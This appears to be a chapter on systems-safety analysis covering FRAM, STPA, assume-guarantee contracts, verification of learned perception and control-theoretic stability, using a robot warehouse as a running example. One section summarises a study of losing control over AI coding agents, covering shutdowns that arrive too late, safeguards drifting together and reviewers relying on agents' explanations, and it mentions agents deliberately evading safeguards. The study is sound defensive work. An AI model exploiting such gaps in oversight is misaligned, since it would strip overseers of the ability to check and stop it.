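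Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundary visible and help people cope near it, since a campaign for more careful work only moves work away from the boundary for a while. In the warehouse, the manager could receive a weekly count of near misses along with the count of boxes. This is good advice if near misses are common enough to count. However, Rasmussen's picture has no scale, so an analyst can't use it to calculate how far the warehouse is from the boundary.

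### Functional resonance

Hollnagel (2018) argues in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that an accident can happen without a component failure or a mistake. Written instructions never cover every situation, so people continually adjust their work to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments are approximate, but they are why work usually goes well. Hollnagel concludes that success and failure come about in much the same way, and that analysts should find out how a job normally succeeds before asking why it once went wrong.

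Variation in any one activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident. But variations in several activities can coincide and either cancel out or amplify one another. Hollnagel calls the amplification *functional resonance*, by analogy with a swing that goes higher when small pushes come at the right moments.

FRAM has four steps. The analyst (1) identifies and describes the job's activities, which Hollnagel calls functions; (2) describes how each one varies; (3) looks for variations that could reinforce one another; and (4) recommends ways to monitor and manage them. A function can belong to a person, an organisation or a machine, and its name is a verb phrase such as "to halt the robots". The analyst should base the description on how people really do the work, which may differ from the manual.

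She then describes each function by up to six aspects. One function is the supervisor's job of halting the robots when a worker steps into the aisle to pick up a dropped box.

| Aspect | Meaning | "To halt the robots" | Linked function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A worker is in the aisle | To pick up dropped boxes |
| Output | The result | Halt command | To drive through the aisle |
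| Precondition | What must be true before the function can start | The supervisor has signed in | To start the shift |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Camera picture | To film the aisle |
| Control | What guides the function | Rule on when to halt | To write the warehouse rules |
| Time | What limits when the function happens | Time until the next robot arrives | To schedule crossings |

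Unlike an input, a precondition doesn't start anything. For example, the supervisor can be signed in all day without halting a robot. Two functions have a *coupling* when the output of one is also another aspect of the second. For example, the scheduler sends the supervisor no command, but it affects how much time she has because it determines how soon the next robot arrives.

Every aspect must connect to another function, and Hollnagel's software marks unconnected aspects with a red ring. Like the four questions in STPA, the software can find gaps only in what the analyst has entered, so Hollnagel's claim that the method itself ensures a complete model is too strong. The analyst also has to stop adding functions at some point, so she can treat some as background, assuming that they stay constant during the job.

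In the simplest version of the second step, the analyst describes when each output arrives (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and how precise it is (precise, acceptable or imprecise). An output that is acceptable but not precise forces the next function to adjust, which can make that function vary more. By default, FRAM treats technology as stable, people as varying quickly and widely, and organisations as varying slowly but widely.

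### A slow supervisor and a busy aisle

Suppose the robots' sensors often fail to recognise a worker crouching behind a dropped box, so the warehouse relies on the supervisor to halt the robots. If she takes *t* seconds to react, a robot needs 2*t* + 1 metres to stop. She usually takes three seconds but sometimes four. When the worker steps into the aisle, the nearest robot is usually 12 metres away, but on busy days it is only 8.

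| Supervisor's reaction | Distance needed to stop | Robot 12 metres away | Robot 8 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 7 metres | Stops 5 metres short | Stops 1 metre short |
| 4 seconds | 9 metres | Stops 3 metres short | Hits the worker |

Neither the slow reaction nor the busy aisle causes harm alone. When they coincide, the robot reaches the worker at full speed just as the halt command arrives. A manager who looked into either one separately would find that it had happened many times without an accident.

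The supervisor is also more likely to be slow when the aisle is busy, because she has more to watch. Suppose she is slow on one occasion in ten and the aisle is busy on one in ten. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in 100 occasions. But if she is slow half the time when the aisle is busy, they coincide once in 20.

FRAM can lead an analyst to this combination, because the couplings show that the scheduler affects both the robots' spacing and how much time the supervisor has. To quantify it, the analyst also needs the stopping formula and measurements of how often each variation happens. Hollnagel acknowledges that the method is mainly qualitative and says there is no generally accepted way to express variability numerically. Functional resonance is therefore less exact than the physical resonance it is named after, for which an engineer can calculate the dangerous frequency.

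### Three methods applied to an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied FRAM, STPA and a related method called STECA to a company that uses AI coding agents on its own software. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. They chose methods that don't need probabilities, partly because a catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there are no past cases to count.

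Carlucci and colleagues based the imaginary company on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their models and safety policies, as well as on research and Californian and European law. They asked what could still go wrong if the company already had security controls, monitoring, human review of code, restricted environments for at least some agents, and channels for reporting incidents.

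**Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA)**, which Cody Fleming set out in his 2015 MIT thesis, is a way to examine a system while it is still only a plan. It starts from a document that describes who is supposed to control what, and what feedback they get. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public material and recorded a gap wherever the sources didn't specify something the plan needed. Their procedure is then to compare each of the plan's requirements with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and label it met, violated or unknown.

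Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points where the published plan was incomplete or inconsistent. Four important responsibilities had no named owner: looking after the policy on what agents may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. Other controls had a named enforcer but nobody named to keep the rules up to date. They stress that the companies may have owners for these tasks without disclosing them.

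They also report that a named officer can authorise a model's wider use before a full audit, but that nobody has matching authority to narrow its use. This may be overstated, because their own table lets the same officer restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling. The clearer gap is that nobody is named to pause or restrict a model already in use.

For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues modelled three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. They identified seven commands and 22 unsafe control actions. They used a language model to help write about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and then grouped them into 35 general types, again with a language model's help. An earlier STPA by Mylius had concentrated on leaks of confidential code, whereas this one also covered loss of control over the company's software.

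The example they discuss most is a shutdown command that arrives too late, after the agent has already done harm. This can happen without any component failing. The safety team may recognise the danger but take too long to get a decision, or the warning may take too long to reach the team. The shutdown command would work if tested alone, and it would stop a slower agent in time.

The FRAM model has only six functions. In four of them, developers give work to the agent, the agent writes and runs code, the company reviews and integrates the code, and a monitoring process observes the agent. The other two provide computing infrastructure and set the company's policies. The policy function affects the first four at once.

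Carlucci and colleagues call it *correlated control drift*. Over months, the company makes more exceptions to its permission rules, and its review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure for productivity and all reduce the margin of safety. This is Rasmussen's drift with several safeguards weakening at once. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes. One harmful change in 1,000 then gets past all three. If the same pressure doubles each safeguard's miss rate to 20 per cent, eight in 1,000 get through.

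A model upgrade can suddenly do similar damage, because the new model behaves differently and the company may have adjusted its safeguards to the old one. Checks on the agent's work can also become less independent. People and tests gradually come to judge its later work partly against code it wrote earlier. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation along with its code, which can lead them to check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code on its own.

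To get these results, the researchers had to override FRAM's assumption that technology varies little. An AI agent can respond to similar tasks in quite different ways, as a person might, but it works much faster. Carlucci and colleagues suggest extending the method to cover functions that are neither human nor conventional technology. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best under imperfect conditions, so these results don't cover an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards.

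All three analyses used public documents, which is their most important limitation. FRAM is supposed to describe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues could describe only how companies say the work is done. They did not check any findings against a company's operations, and they don't rank the dangers because they lack the data. They also acknowledge that other analysts would probably produce different models and that using language models may have affected which scenarios they considered.

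They describe FRAM's findings as different in kind from STPA's, but the difference seems smaller, since their STPA scenarios already include people who trust the agent too much and people who slowly get used to warning signs. FRAM added an account of how the safeguards are linked. An analyst who examined the commands one at a time could easily have missed that a single set of policies might weaken all the safeguards.

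### Does FRAM predict accidents?

Explaining an accident afterwards is a weak test of FRAM for the same reason it is a weak test of STAMP. Work always varies, so an investigator who knows the outcome can nearly always find variations that led to it, and can easily overlook the many that cancelled out on other days.

*Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 193 documents about the method. The reviewers had long experience with FRAM and included Hollnagel, so they were not neutral, but they discuss its weaknesses openly. Researchers had used it to re-examine many accidents, including the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster and the collision of an Uber test vehicle with a pedestrian in Arizona. Patriarca and colleagues point out that these studies very often rely on official accident reports. Analysts therefore work from facts that somebody else selected, often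 with a different theory in mind, and have little information about normal days.

Forward-looking uses have become more common, especially since 2016, and include air traffic control, hospitals and shipping. In one maritime study, participants used FRAM to find organisational hazards that they had not been able to find with a fault tree alone. A comparison of several methods for analysing errors in blood transfusion found that none stood out. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reports that Sun and colleagues similarly found advantages and disadvantages in each of the four methods they applied to automatic braking in cars, which included FRAM, STPA and FMEA. These studies compare what analysts listed or understood, not whether the accidents they expected later happened.

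Some researchers have tried to make FRAM more precise. One group turned a FRAM model of an air traffic warning system into a form that software could check automatically. The check showed that several small variations could together have a large effect on the whole system. This method derives a system property from the system's parts and their connections, but the result is only as reliable as the model, and the computing effort limits the method to small models.

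A stronger test would compare predictions with later events. Researchers have made similar comparisons for other methods. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, then compared the findings with the hospital trust's incident reports. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared the risks identified by two other forward-looking methods with those found by looking back, at a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. Patriarca and colleagues don't describe a study that checked FRAM's recorded predictions against later accidents, though later or unpublished work may have done so.

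Such a test can be simple. Suppose a FRAM model of a busy warehouse has 100 couplings, and the analyst marks the 20 she considers most dangerous. The owner seals the list until ten more incidents have happened, and investigators who haven't seen it decide which coupling each incident mainly involved. If every coupling were equally likely to be involved, about two of the ten incidents would fall on the list, and seven or more would do so by luck in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. For a fairer comparison, an experienced supervisor would also choose 20 couplings without using FRAM, since the supervisor might do just as well as the analyst.

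A safe warehouse could go years without an incident, but its robots can record every crossing, delay and sudden stop, which makes near misses easier to study. AI companies could similarly track the measures that Carlucci and colleagues recommend, such as the number and age of exceptions to permission rules and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. The researchers suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence. If these figures worsened together before serious mistakes became more common, that would be better evidence for correlated drift than another explanation of a past accident.

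## Can guarantees about the parts be combined into a guarantee about the whole?

STPA and FRAM can help an analyst find dangerous combinations, but can't prove that she has found them all. Engineers who want a proof often use *contracts*. A contract pairs an assumption *A* about a part's surroundings with a guarantee *G* that the part must meet whenever *A* holds. With a contract for every part, an engineer can try to derive a guarantee for the whole system without knowing how any part works inside.

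The idea of a contract comes from programming. A square-root routine might assume that its input isn't negative and guarantee that its output squared equals the input. Bertrand Meyer popularised this style as "design by contract". A robot keeps acting and reacting, so its contract has to cover what happens over time. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed an early general model of such contracts in a European research project, and Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, brought the many later versions into one theory. They had in mind manufacturers such as carmakers, which buy subsystems from several suppliers and often discover late that these don't fit together. They cite a 2008 survey in which 63 per cent of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late.

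### A proof that the robots will stop in time

Suppose the warehouse scheduler tracks both robots and sends them a stop message if they are heading towards each other. The engineers write two contracts.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot | A stop message arrives within 0.5 seconds after the scheduler sends it | The robot travels at most 2 metres after the scheduler sends the message |
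| Scheduler | The robots report their positions correctly | It sends the stop message while the robots are still at least 4 metres apart |

A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 1 metre while the message is on its way and another metre while braking, so it can meet its guarantee. Two robots together travel at most 4 metres, and the scheduler guarantees at least that much room. The engineer can therefore complete the proof without looking at the robots' code.

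Now suppose that robots report their positions more often as they approach each other, and that this extra radio traffic raises the delay to 1 second. Each robot then covers 2 metres before the message arrives and needs another metre to brake, so together they need 6 metres but have only 4. They collide at full speed just as the message arrives.

Every part kept its contract. The scheduler sent the message in time, and the robots had guaranteed to stop within 2 metres only if the message took no longer than 0.5 seconds. Both contracts assumed that it would, but the robots' own messages, which neither contract limited, made it take longer. Benveniste and colleagues write that one recurring reason manufacturers and suppliers have to redo work is that they lack information about how parts interfere with each other through shared resources.

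### The rule for joining two contracts

To make such proofs systematic, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, treat a contract as two sets of histories, where a history is a complete record of what happens over time. *A* contains the histories in which the assumption holds, *G* those in which the guarantee holds, and *M* those that the part's own behaviour allows. The part satisfies its contract if

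*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

In words, the part meets its guarantee in every history where its surroundings meet the assumption. Histories where the assumption fails don't count against the part, so adding them all to *G* makes no difference, and it keeps the remaining formulas short.

Two parts with contracts (*A*<sub>1</sub>, *G*<sub>1</sub>) and (*A*<sub>2</sub>, *G*<sub>2</sub>) together have the contract (*A*, *G*), where

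*G* = *G*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>2</sub> and *A* = (*A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ ¬(*G*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>2</sub>).

When two parts are combined, the pair guarantees everything that either part guarantees. Its surroundings must meet both parts' assumptions, except in histories where at least one part breaks its guarantee. Because of this exception, one part's guarantee can satisfy the other's assumption.

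Suppose the radio's supplier also writes a contract, which assumes at most 50 messages per second and guarantees a delay of at most 0.5 seconds. When the engineer combines it with the robots' contract, she can drop the assumption about delay because the radio guarantees it. The limit of 50 messages per second remains, so she can see that somebody has to enforce it. The engineer could have used the rule to find the problem before the collision, but only if the supplier had written the limit down.

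Contracts also help with replacing parts. One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

*A*′ ⊇ *A* and *G*′ ⊆ *G*.

A new robot that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs only half a metre to stop, so it can wait 0.75 seconds for the message and still travel no more than 2 metres. It refines the old contract, and the owner can use it without repeating the proof. The earlier update that made robot B brake at 1 metre per second squared doesn't refine the contract, because B would travel 3 metres. The firm that owns B can work this out before releasing the update, without seeing robot A's code or showing anyone its own, so contracts work well when the parts have different owners. Benveniste and colleagues prove more generally that if two contracts are compatible and suppliers refine each one separately, the refined parts still fit together and meet the joint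 contract.

The industrial partners in the European project reported that contracts had substantially improved their requirements. They were judging their own project, but the benefit is plausible, since an engineer who has to write down the longest delay her robot can tolerate may well ask what could lengthen it. A full mathematical analysis takes much more work. Even the simple parking garage used as an example in *Contracts for System Design* was much too complex to analyse by hand.

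### When each guarantee depends on the other

The owner still has to keep the radio traffic below 50 messages per second. Suppose each robot sends 20 messages per second, but sends every message twice if messages have been taking longer than 0.5 seconds. The robots are guaranteed to send at most 40 messages per second together, as long as the delay stays within 0.5 seconds. The radio is guaranteed to keep the delay within that limit, as long as it carries at most 50 messages per second. Each guarantee depends on the other, so the argument is circular.

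The circular argument can still be valid if each part's behaviour depends on what the other has already done. Before the robots start, there is no traffic and no delay, so both assumptions hold. Suppose they have held up to some moment. The traffic so far determines the delay of the next message, so the delay stays within its limit a little longer. The traffic also stays within its limit, because the delay so far determines whether the robots repeat their next messages. The engineer can repeat this argument for as long as the system runs.

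In the early 1990s, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out general conditions for this kind of reasoning. Roughly, each guarantee must hold at least one step longer than its assumption has held, and the assumptions must be safety properties in the logician's sense, meaning statements that nothing bad has happened so far. The reasoning can fail if the assumptions are that something good will eventually happen. For example, if two robots block each other and each guarantees that it will eventually back out if the other eventually does, both can stand there forever without breaking their guarantees. The extra step is needed because two robots that report "aisle clear" at the same instant, each relying on the other's report, can both be wrong.

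Even a valid circular proof does not guarantee that the system will recover after its assumptions fail. Suppose a worker's tablet adds 30 messages per second for a few seconds. Total traffic rises to 70, the delay exceeds 0.5 seconds, and the robots start sending every message twice. When the tablet stops, the robots alone are sending 80 messages per second, so the delay stays high and they keep repeating messages. Neither the radio nor the robots have broken a contract, because both assumptions have failed. A better design would let each robot repeat at most one message in five. The two robots would then send at most 48 messages per second whatever the delay, which removes the circular dependency.

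### Parts that nobody can specify exactly

An engineer can calculate a braking distance and write it into a contract. She can't write an equally exact guarantee for a program trained to recognise workers in camera images, because the program has no complete specification and will sometimes be wrong.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that engineers can reasonably hope for a conventional safety-critical program to have no faults, but can't hope for the same from learned models because their failures are too easy to find. Proving properties of networks directly is also difficult, since existing methods can handle only networks with a limited number of neurons, or changes to a limited number of inputs such as pixels. Bensalem and colleagues therefore recommend statistical guarantees,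 and want a formal method for extending these from components to the whole system.

A statistical guarantee depends on how often each kind of input occurs. If *O*(*x*) is the probability that the network receives input *x*, its error rate is the sum of *O*(*x*) over all the inputs that it gets wrong. Suppose robot A's camera program misses 1 per cent of workers in a clear aisle and 20 per cent of those behind a tall load. If 5 per cent of cases involve a tall load, it misses about 2 per cent of workers overall. If robot B's owner switches to taller boxes and tall loads then make up 50 per cent of cases, the program misses 10.5 per cent, which can invalidate a guarantee about robot A's camera even though nobody has changed robot A.

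### What the camera must get right

An engineer can calculate what the rest of a system needs from a network, instead of asking what the network can guarantee. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

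The calculation divides positions and angles into ranges and works as follows:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft's movement, and let the network report anything, however wrong.
2. Mark every state in which the aircraft is off the taxiway or has turned too far as an error.
3. Work backwards from the errors and mark every state in which no report from the network could prevent one.
4. Forbid every report that leads to a marked state. The sequences of reports that remain form the assumption.

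This is the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe, so it doesn't require more accuracy than the system needs. For example, when the aircraft is far to the right and has turned further right, the assumption allows the network to wrongly report either that the aircraft is in the centre or that it is pointing straight ahead. With either mistake alone, the controller still correctly steers left. The assumption rules out both mistakes at once, because the controller would then go straight on.

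The assumption can also be fairly small. In the most detailed version, the network could give 303 different reports and the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, but the assumption had 301 states. A laptop computed the assumption in about 82 seconds.

However, Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption. They considered a proof infeasible because the network is complex and the camera and weather are hard to model. They suggested using the assumption to test the network or to monitor its reports during use. In their calculations, the probability that the network would violate the assumption at some point approached certainty as the journey got longer, even for the more accurate of two versions, so a monitor based on the assumption would eventually have to intervene. Some interventions would be unnecessary, because a monitor with access only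 to the network's reports has to be stricter than one that also has access to the true position.

### From error rates to the risk of leaving the taxiway

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed the same system with probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures for which they knew the right answers, and replaced the camera and network in their model with a table of how often the network made each mistake. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network gave the right answer 67.5 per cent of the time, a left turn 30.4 per cent and a right turn 2.1 per cent.

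A reader can use the published tables to trace one error through the loop. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. There is a 25.6 per cent chance that the network reports the position correctly but wrongly reports a left turn. The controller then steers right, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. At the next step there is a 3.6 per cent chance that the network reports a central position and a left turn. The controller steers right again and the aircraft turns too far. The chance of this sequence is about 0.9 per cent. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the chances of all the sequences that end in an error, and it did so for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

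The result is a probability for the whole system, derived from measurements of one part and a model of the others, which is what a theory of the whole should provide. But it relies on the pictures being representative and on conditions staying the same. The model also treats each mistake as independent of the last, although a shadow that causes one camera error is more likely to cause another. If the first mistake about the angle always persisted into the second step, the chance of the sequence above would be about 9 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent.

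The number of pictures matters too. In 2,101 pictures of an aircraft turned to the left, the network never classified the aircraft as turned to the right, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. But by the same reasoning as for miles driven without a death, we can conclude only that the mistake's rate is probably below 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate how much such uncertainty affects the final probability, leaving out mistakes they had never observed, but the calculation didn't get beyond four steps in two hours.

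A mistake by the network doesn't always put the aircraft in danger, so testing the network alone can direct attention to images that cause harmless errors. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a search for sequences of images that make the whole loop fail, again with aircraft taxiing as an example.

### Contracts with probabilities, and newer results

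Engineers can also put a probability into each contract, an idea that Gössler, Xu and Girault (2010) explored in *Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design*. If one contract holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent and another with at least 98 per cent, both hold together with at least 97 per cent. This is true even if their failures are linked, because the engineer adds the failure probabilities instead of multiplying them. The bound weakens quickly as contracts are added. For 200 robots with contracts that each hold with a probability of 99.9 per cent, it guarantees only an 80 per cent probability that all the contracts hold.

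*ScenicProver* (2025) uses contracts of this kind to verify systems with learned components. It defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the probability that a run meets the guarantee or violates the assumption. Interpreting that probability therefore requires knowing how often the assumption holds. If it holds in only a tenth of runs and the part misses the guarantee in half of those, the part still satisfies its contract in 95 per cent of runs.

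*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a statistical limit on how wrong a network's estimates can be, and this limit can vary with the system's state. It then calculates every state the system could reach within a set time and checks whether any of them is unsafe.

In the basic form of conformal prediction, the technique that provides the limit, an engineer measures the network's error on, for example, 99 test pictures and uses the 95th smallest as the limit. The error on a new picture from the same source then has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger. But this guarantee covers only one picture. To be 95 per cent sure about 100 pictures in a row by adding up the risks, she would need a limit that the error on each picture has at most a 0.05 per cent chance of exceeding, and finding it would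 take at least 1,999 test pictures.

*Perception contracts* bring this closer to ordinary contracts. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract as a simplified stand-in for the network that allows every estimate the real network could give, in at least some of the relevant conditions. The engineer then proves that the system stays within a set of safe states when it uses the stand-in. Rueß and Burton write a similar requirement for emergency braking as EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that if the car starts in a safe state, braking must leave it in one.

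Researchers have built perception contracts from data for lane-keeping cars and automatically landing aircraft, and used them to prove, for example, that the car stays in its lane. The proof assumes that the network stays within the contract, and the evidence for that assumption still comes from the data.

The taxiing, lane-keeping and landing examples are small compared with a city street, since each involves a single vehicle. A model of two aircraft that can affect each other might need up to 92,709², or about 8.6 billion, pairs of states. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a chain of contracts linking neural networks to conventional planning and control, but it is a research agenda rather than a finished method. Work on contracts for conventional parts is more advanced. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) is about computing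 contracts automatically, and cites a 2026 study by Rouquette, Pinto and Incer that used contracts in the early design of aerospace systems.

### What contracts leave out

Contracts can't protect a system from an assumption nobody has written down. In the warehouse, the engineers could add a limit on radio traffic once they had thought of it, but the delay might also depend on a metal shelf or a neighbour's equipment. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) attempts to organise the assumptions behind such proofs. STPA could also help, because its questions about late commands might prompt an engineer to ask what delays them. It seems sensible to use hazard analysis to look for assumptions and contracts to work out their consequences.

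Some requirements don't fit into an ordinary contract because they compare several histories, so a single history can't show whether the system meets them. Secrecy is one example, as with the two machines that were secure alone but leaked together. Another is that a slightly darker picture should lead to almost the same steering. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called such requirements *hyperproperties* in a 2010 paper.

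Refinement can destroy a hyperproperty. Suppose a robot picks one of two routes at random, so that a thief can't tell from its route whether it is carrying medicine. Its contract allows either route. The owner then installs a program that always sends the robot left with medicine and right with everything else. The contract still allows each trip, so the new program refines the old one, but the thief can now tell from the route whether the robot is carrying medicine.

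*Hypercontracts* (2021) offers a richer theory that builds contracts from sets of components. If a component is a set of histories, a set of components is a set of sets of histories, which is the form a hyperproperty takes. Methods for checking hyperproperties automatically include those in *Automata-Based Software Model Checking of Hyperproperties* (2023) and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). The work of checking grows quickly, however, because comparing two runs of one system can be as hard as analysing two systems side by side.

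Finally, parts change after the proof. For a conventional part, the engineer can check whether the new version refines the old contract. For a retrained network, she has to measure the errors again, and she may have to do this even when only the other parts have changed, as with the taller boxes. Adding a part can also break an assumption. If a third robot joins the warehouse, and each may send up to 24 messages per second, the total can reach 72 and the radio's delay guarantee no longer holds. The contracts let the owner discover this before the robot arrives, by adding three numbers. She would need different mathematics to find out whether a small disturbance grows as it passes along a line of robots.

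## Why can stable machines become unstable when they react to one another?

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system using measurements of what it does. An engineer can use it to calculate, from a few measurements of each machine, whether a small disturbance will die out or grow as the machines react to one another.

*Feedback* means that a system's output affects its later input. A thermostat's feedback counteracts disturbances, because a colder room gets more heat. In the Flash Crash, feedback made disturbances larger. If each contract the fund's program sold led to 12 trades in the next minute, the program's 9 per cent rule would make it sell another 1.08 contracts, so each round of sales would be 8 per cent larger than the last.

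Here, a system is *stable* if a limited disturbance has only a limited effect. Its *gain* is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. For example, a robot has a gain of 0.8 if its speed never changes by more than 0.8 times the change it reacts to. Engineers often measure a signal's size by squaring it and adding up the result over time, so a long disturbance counts for more than a short one of the same strength.

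### The small-gain theorem

George Zames published the small-gain theorem in 1966. *Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (2021) gives a version for two stable systems that feed their outputs into each other. The loop they form is stable if the product of their gains is below 1 and the loop's equations have exactly one solution for every outside disturbance.

Suppose warehouse robots A and B each adjust their speed to the other's, with gains of 0.8 and 1.1. Something knocks A's speed off by 0.1 metres per second. B responds with a change of at most 0.11, and A responds to that with at most 0.088. Each trip round the loop multiplies the disturbance by at most 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Even if all the responses add up, A's speed changes by at most

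0.1 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.88) ≈ 0.83 metres per second.

The loop is therefore stable even though B amplifies disturbances.

If the gains are 0.9 and 1.2, their product is 1.08, and a disturbance could double after nine trips round the loop. The theorem then doesn't guarantee stability, but the loop may still be stable because the calculation uses two worst-case assumptions.

The small-gain theorem assumes that both robots react most strongly to the same kind of disturbance. But A might reach its gain of 0.9 only for slow changes in speed, and B its gain of 1.2 only for rapid ones. *When Small Gain Meets Small Phase* (2022) gives a version of the theorem in which the product of the two gains has to be below 1 separately at each frequency, meaning the number of times a disturbance rises and falls per second.

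The calculation also assumes that every response adds to the disturbance. A heater that responds very strongly to a cold room can still be stable because it pushes the temperature back towards the target. It can become unstable if the heat arrives so late that the room is already too warm. A second theorem covers timing. Roughly, a loop whose feedback opposes disturbances is stable if the lags around it add up to less than half a cycle. According to *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026), a loop is stable if it meets either the gain condition or the timing condition at each frequency.

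With more than two machines, checking each loop separately isn't always enough. Suppose three robots each react to both of the others with a gain of 0.6. The gains in a loop between any two robots multiply to only 0.36. But if all three change speed by 0.1, each can respond to the other two by changing its own speed by 0.12, so the disturbance can grow by 20 per cent each time. In *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005) handle such cases by putting all the gains into a matrix. For constant gains, their condition is essentially that the matrix's spectral radius, the long-run factor by which it multiplies disturbances, is below 1. It is 1.2 for these robots, and would be 0.8 if each gain were 0.4.

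An engineer can also analyse a system in stages, much as she would combine contracts. Once a loop passes the test, she can treat it as a single part with its own gain. The loop of A and B, with A's speed as its output, has a gain of at most 0.8/(1 − 0.88), or about 6.7. Any part she connects to it in a further loop then needs a gain below 0.15 to pass. Each stage builds on the worst-case estimates from the one before, so a large system can easily fail the test even though it is stable.

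Jan Willems generalised the approach in 1972 with his theory of *dissipativity*. It assigns each part a quantity *V*, similar to stored energy, that is never negative and can't rise by more than the part receives from outside:

*V*(end) − *V*(start) ≤ ∫ *w*(*u*, *y*) d*t*,

where *u* is the input, *y* is the output and *w* is the rate of supply. If *w* = *g*²*u*² − *y*², the part has a gain of at most *g*. If *w* = *uy*, the part is *passive*, like an electrical circuit without a power source. When two passive parts form a loop that opposes disturbances, whatever one supplies the other receives, so their total stored energy can't grow, however large their gains. The engineer still has to find a suitable *V* for each part, which can be difficult if the part is complicated.

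### When a small dip in speed grows from car to car

*Adaptive cruise control* (ACC) measures the distance to the car ahead and keeps a gap the driver has chosen, usually measured in seconds. In a line of such cars, each reacts only to the one in front, so the cars don't form a feedback loop. Each car can be stable, settling at a steady speed behind a steady leader, while a disturbance still grows as it travels back along the line. A line is *string stable* if disturbances don't grow in this way.

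Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls gently at frequency *ω*. The next car's speed rises and falls at the same frequency, but *G*(*ω*) times as much. After *n* identical cars the factor is *G*(*ω*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so string stability requires *G*(*ω*) ≤ 1 at every frequency. If *G*(*ω*) is 1.1, a dip of 1 metre per second becomes about 2.6 after ten cars and 6.7 after twenty.

The factor depends on how the car reacts. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use a common model in which a car's acceleration is

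*k*<sub>1</sub>(*s* − *d* − *hv*) + *k*<sub>2</sub>(*v*<sub>ahead</sub> − *v*).

Here *s* is the distance to the car ahead, *v* is the car's own speed, *d* is the gap when both cars are standing still and *h* is the chosen time gap. The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> determine how strongly the car reacts to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed. Without sensor delays, this gives

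*G*(*ω*)² = (*k*<sub>1</sub>² + *k*<sub>2</sub>²*ω*²) / ((*k*<sub>1</sub> − *ω*²)² + (*k*<sub>1</sub>*h* + *k*<sub>2</sub>)²*ω*²).

Multiplying out shows that *G*(*ω*) ≤ 1 when *ω*² + *k*<sub>1</sub>(*k*<sub>1</sub>*h*² + 2*k*<sub>2</sub>*h* − 2) ≥ 0. This is hardest to satisfy for very slow waves, where *ω* is close to zero, so the line is string stable if

*k*<sub>1</sub>*h*² + 2*k*<sub>2</sub>*h* ≥ 2.

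A longer time gap or a stronger reaction makes the condition easier to meet. A car that keeps a fixed distance in metres has a time gap of *h* = 0, so it can never meet the condition.

### Road tests of cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven different 2018 cars from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a leader through planned speed changes, and they fitted the model to the results without needing the manufacturers' software. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. With the published constants, the left side of the condition above is between 0.30 and 0.89, well short of 2. The real cars also had sensor delays, which make the condition harder to meet.

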